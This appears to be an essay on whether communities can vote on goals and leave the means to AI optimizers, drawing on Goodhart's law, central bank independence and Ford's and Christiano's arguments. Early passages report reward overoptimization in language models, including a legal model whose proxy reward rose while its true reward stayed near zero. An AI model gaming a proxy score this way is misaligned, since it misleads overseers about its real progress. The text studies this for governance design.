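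Researchers have observed a similar pattern in language models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimized models against an imperfect learned score. Beyond some point, further optimization worsened results on a stronger "gold-standard" score. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when the researchers picked the answer with the highest learned score from many.

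According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a higher score usually means better quality early in training. Strong optimization then leads to unusual answers that were rare in the data used to build the score, and the score is least reliable for those answers. An optimizer that tries tax schedules unlike any in the historical record would face the same danger.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a recent example, a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward favored surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scorings, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The model did not get worse at the real task, but anyone watching only the proxy would have thought it was steadily improving.

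Communities can respond by limiting how much the system optimizes. In the lake example, stopping after three projects gives the best wild stock. To know when to stop, the community needs a second measure, such as a count of unmarked wild fish. That measure should stay out of the optimizer's score so that it doesn't become a target too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends checking a finished system with human judgments that were not used in its training. The cap on rule changes in Zhang and colleagues' framework also helps, because it keeps new rules close to ones that people have already experienced.

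Goodhart's law also affects officials who are given targets, so the problem is not unique to separating value-setting from optimization in AI systems. But a more powerful optimizer finds more ways to satisfy a formula without achieving its purpose. The choice of objective therefore matters more as AI improves, and a formula that worked for years under a weak optimizer may fail under a strong one.

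### From a phrase to a formula

Most people would vote on a phrase, and someone would have to translate it into a formula. Suppose the three workers agree that "the poorest should not fall behind". An analyst could interpret this in several ways. The table counts income after tax, including the shared payment, and gives the lowest tax rate that satisfies each interpretation:

| Interpretation | Tax rate | Total earnings before tax |
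|---|---|---|
| Nobody's income is below 1.2 | 8.5 percent | 12.8 |
| The lowest income is as high as possible | 36 percent | 8.9 |
| Nobody's income is below 60 percent of the middle income | 43 percent | 8.0 |
| The gap between the highest and lowest incomes is as small as possible | 100 percent | 0 |

With a 100 percent tax, everyone stops working and the income gap disappears because nobody has any income. No voter wanted that, but it fits the goal as worded. The other three options are all reasonable, and whoever chooses among them has more influence over the tax than most voters.

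Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that making vague values precise is itself a political choice. They discuss a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with arrest photos. The software wrongly matched some members, 40 percent of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than recommended for such a serious use. Both sides wanted to protect people from harm, but they disagreed about what protection required and who was responsible for it.

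In a debate with Hanson, the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz raised the related problem that a legislature might define its measure of welfare badly, which Hanson acknowledges. Under Abramowicz's alternative, "predictocracy", evaluators judge a policy after its effects are known, and markets predict their judgment. No one has to write a complete formula in advance. Deep Funding's markets similarly try to predict what jurors will decide. But evaluators can make mistakes too, and Abramowicz does not think it is obvious whether their errors or the legislature's would be worse.

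A community can also vote on several formulas instead of a phrase. Dobbe and colleagues add that people need ways to object while a system is being designed, trained and used, because some conflicts appear only later. The translation problem rules out separating goals from means when voters approve a slogan and engineers do the rest, but not when writing the formula counts as part of choosing the goal.

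### Citizens choose aims and experts choose means

Christiano's version of the split already answers part of this objection, because it requires citizens to set reasonably definite aims, decide how to trade them off when they conflict, and choose the constraints on how society pursues them.

He divides the work this way for two main reasons. First, citizens should be in charge, but running a government should not take up time they need for work and family. Second, people disagree so deeply about basic values that there is no public standard for identifying moral experts. Giving some people more votes on aims because of their supposed wisdom would openly favour their interests over everyone else's. There are experts on how fish stocks recover, though, so relying on them for the means doesn't have the same problem.

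Bleeding Heart Libertarians objects that many voters reason as badly about values as they do about facts. That may be true, but it leaves open whose values should count instead.

A harder problem is how citizens can check whether experts have served their aims. Christiano's critics compare voters to the owner of a yacht, who chooses the destination and leaves the sailing to a captain. The owner can at least see whether the yacht has arrived. If unemployment doubles under a party that promised full employment, the party may have failed, or it may have prevented something worse. Voters would need expert knowledge to tell the difference.

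Christiano once thought it was enough for experts to pursue citizens' aims, whether or not citizens could tell. He changed his mind in response to the philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija and now thinks citizens need reasonable grounds for confidence that experts are doing this. Competition between experts, penalties for misconduct and people whose knowledge overlaps with the experts' can supply these grounds. If a party relies on bad science, other scientists have an incentive to expose it, and citizens can notice their objections without following the technical argument.

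These safeguards don't come automatically with an AI optimizer. If a single company runs it and keeps the simulation secret, nobody else knows enough to raise an alarm, which is another reason to pay for outside audits.

### How the split has worked in central banks

Central banks have tried a similar split for decades. Debelle and Fischer's 1994 conference paper, *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, distinguishes goal independence, where a bank sets the final aims of monetary policy, from instrument independence, where it chooses how to achieve them. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government set its goals.

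Debelle and Fischer favour this arrangement because fighting inflation involves a value judgment, since reducing it quickly can deepen a recession. In the 1980s, Germany lost output worth 21.2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) while bringing inflation down by about 6 percentage points, or 3.6 percent of GDP per point. The United States lost 16.2 percent for a reduction of 8.8 points, or 1.8 percent per point. Germany's central bank was famous for its independence and low inflation, but these figures suggest that independence didn't reduce the output lost in bringing inflation down. Debelle and Fischer conclude that a bank isolated from politics should not decide how much unemployment to accept for stable prices.

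Some evidence from central banks suggests that freedom over means is what matters. In a VoxEU column, Ed Balls, James Howat and Anna Stansbury report that in advanced economies in the 1980s, inflation was lower where central banks had more control over their instruments, but was unrelated to how well banks were protected from government influence over appointments. By the 2000s, almost all these banks controlled their instruments, so researchers could no longer make the same comparison.

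The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* objects that studies rely on what the law says and overlook how much independence central banks have in practice. In 2017, Guy Debelle still supported the split between goals and means, but his *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* concedes that the case for advanced economies rests mostly on assertion, because nobody can know what would have happened with less independence.

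A larger study suggests that the surrounding institutions matter. *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, by Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, covers 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. In democracies, laws that made central banks more independent slowed the growth of the money supply relative to output. In autocracies, the effect was not significant. If the same is true of AI optimizers, a published objective will achieve little where nobody can hold the government to it.

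Goals and means are also hard to separate in practice. An inflation target doesn't specify how quickly a central bank should bring inflation back to it, although the speed affects who loses a job. Since the 2008 financial crisis, central banks have also bought large quantities of bonds, which can raise the prices of houses and other assets and so benefit their owners. Debelle argues that monetary policy has always affected the distribution of wealth, but accepts that larger effects could weaken the case for letting central banks choose the means.

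Financial stability is a harder case still. People agree that the financial system was unstable in 2008, but they disagree about how to measure stability and how much growth to give up for it. In *Central Bank Independence Revisited*, Balls, Howat and Stansbury want politicians to have more say over the goals of the central bank's newer powers in this area, while the bank keeps control of its instruments. The VoxEU column proposes a separate body, chaired by the finance minister, to set the goals. An optimizer with an equally vague goal would need similar supervision throughout its term.

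Politicians who can't choose the means may try to influence them through appointments. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) found that appointments of central bank governors became more political, particularly after reforms meant to protect the banks from interference. Political appointments were associated with less independence in practice and worse economic results.

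US President Donald Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. In June 2026, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook stay while the case continues (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). It also ruled that presidents may dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will. A government that could not overrule an AI optimizer might instead replace its operator or change its training data, so the rules for doing either matter as much as the vote on the objective.

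Central banks are also an unusually easy case because they have only a few main instruments and a target the public can check every month. Their governors answer questions in parliament, whereas an AI tax planner would need a person to answer for it.

### Keeping AI out of policy

The computer scientist Bryan Ford would not let AI choose the means. In *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* (2020), Ford uses "mechanism" to mean a neutral tool, such as a sensor that measures a car's speed, rather than a set of rules such as a tax schedule. Ford would let AI run the sensor but require people to decide whether the police should stop the driver. Ford would also make it illegal for AI to recommend policy.

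Two of Ford's four reasons are that systems that learn from past decisions absorb the biases in those decisions and treat the past as a guide to what is right. These points apply less directly to an optimizer that searches for tax rates in a simulation, because it isn't copying earlier tax officials. They still apply to its model of how people behave, which may be wrong about groups that are rare in the data.

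Ford's next reason is that people must be able to understand and contest the law. An AI-designed tax can partly meet this requirement, since the AI Economist's schedule is a list of seven rates that anyone can read. But people can't easily contest the reasoning behind the rates. Zheng and colleagues could not fully explain the schedules, so an official would struggle to tell a taxpayer why one bracket paid more than the next.

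The last reason is that an AI would be an unaccountable guardian, and its aims would drift from those of the people it governs as their interests changed. Repeated votes on the objective address this drift if people can also replace the optimizer. Ford doubts that human approval would be enough, because busy officials tend to accept whatever the machine suggests. Councils could require staff to present at least one alternative that the optimizer did not produce, but this would take time and might become a formality.

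Ford's position also depends on separating values from technique, though he draws the line in a different place. He admits that no technology is fully neutral. For example, a speed sensor that makes more mistakes in the rain affects whom the police stop.

### Mediation instead of optimization

Others think AI should help people understand their disagreements and leave the decision to them. They see most hard policy questions as conflicts between values, which more computing power can't resolve. A mediating AI would show the three workers how each tax rate affects all of them, without recommending a rate.

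Mediation avoids letting a single formula decide, and people could reject an outcome for reasons that nobody had written down. But the AI would still influence the result by choosing which effects to show, so those choices would need much the same checks as an optimizer's forecasts. Mediation is also slow. A community can discuss one tax schedule a year, but it can't hold a meeting about every bus route or donated crate of food.

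The two approaches can work together. An optimizer could find the best rule for each of several objectives, and a mediating AI could then help people compare the results before they vote. This weakens the separation between goals and means but answers many of the objections to it.

### Decisions that suit the split

Despite these objections, separating goals from means may still work when people can measure most of what they care about, see the results soon and reverse a bad choice. Bus routes meet these conditions well. Fishing quotas meet them if the optimizer has to leave a safe reserve of fish, because a collapsed stock may never recover. Income taxes are a harder case, since people disagree about fairness as well as results, and high earners who leave because of the tax may not return.

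The objections are strong enough to rule out separating goals from means in decisions about how officials may treat people. Suppose a town votes to reduce crime and lets an optimizer decide which neighbourhoods the police should watch. Recorded crime is a poor measure of actual crime because police find more offences where they look for them. Residents also mind being treated as suspects, even if burglaries fall. The town could add a constraint for each complaint, but its residents would then be deciding how the police should work, which is the choice they had handed to the optimizer.
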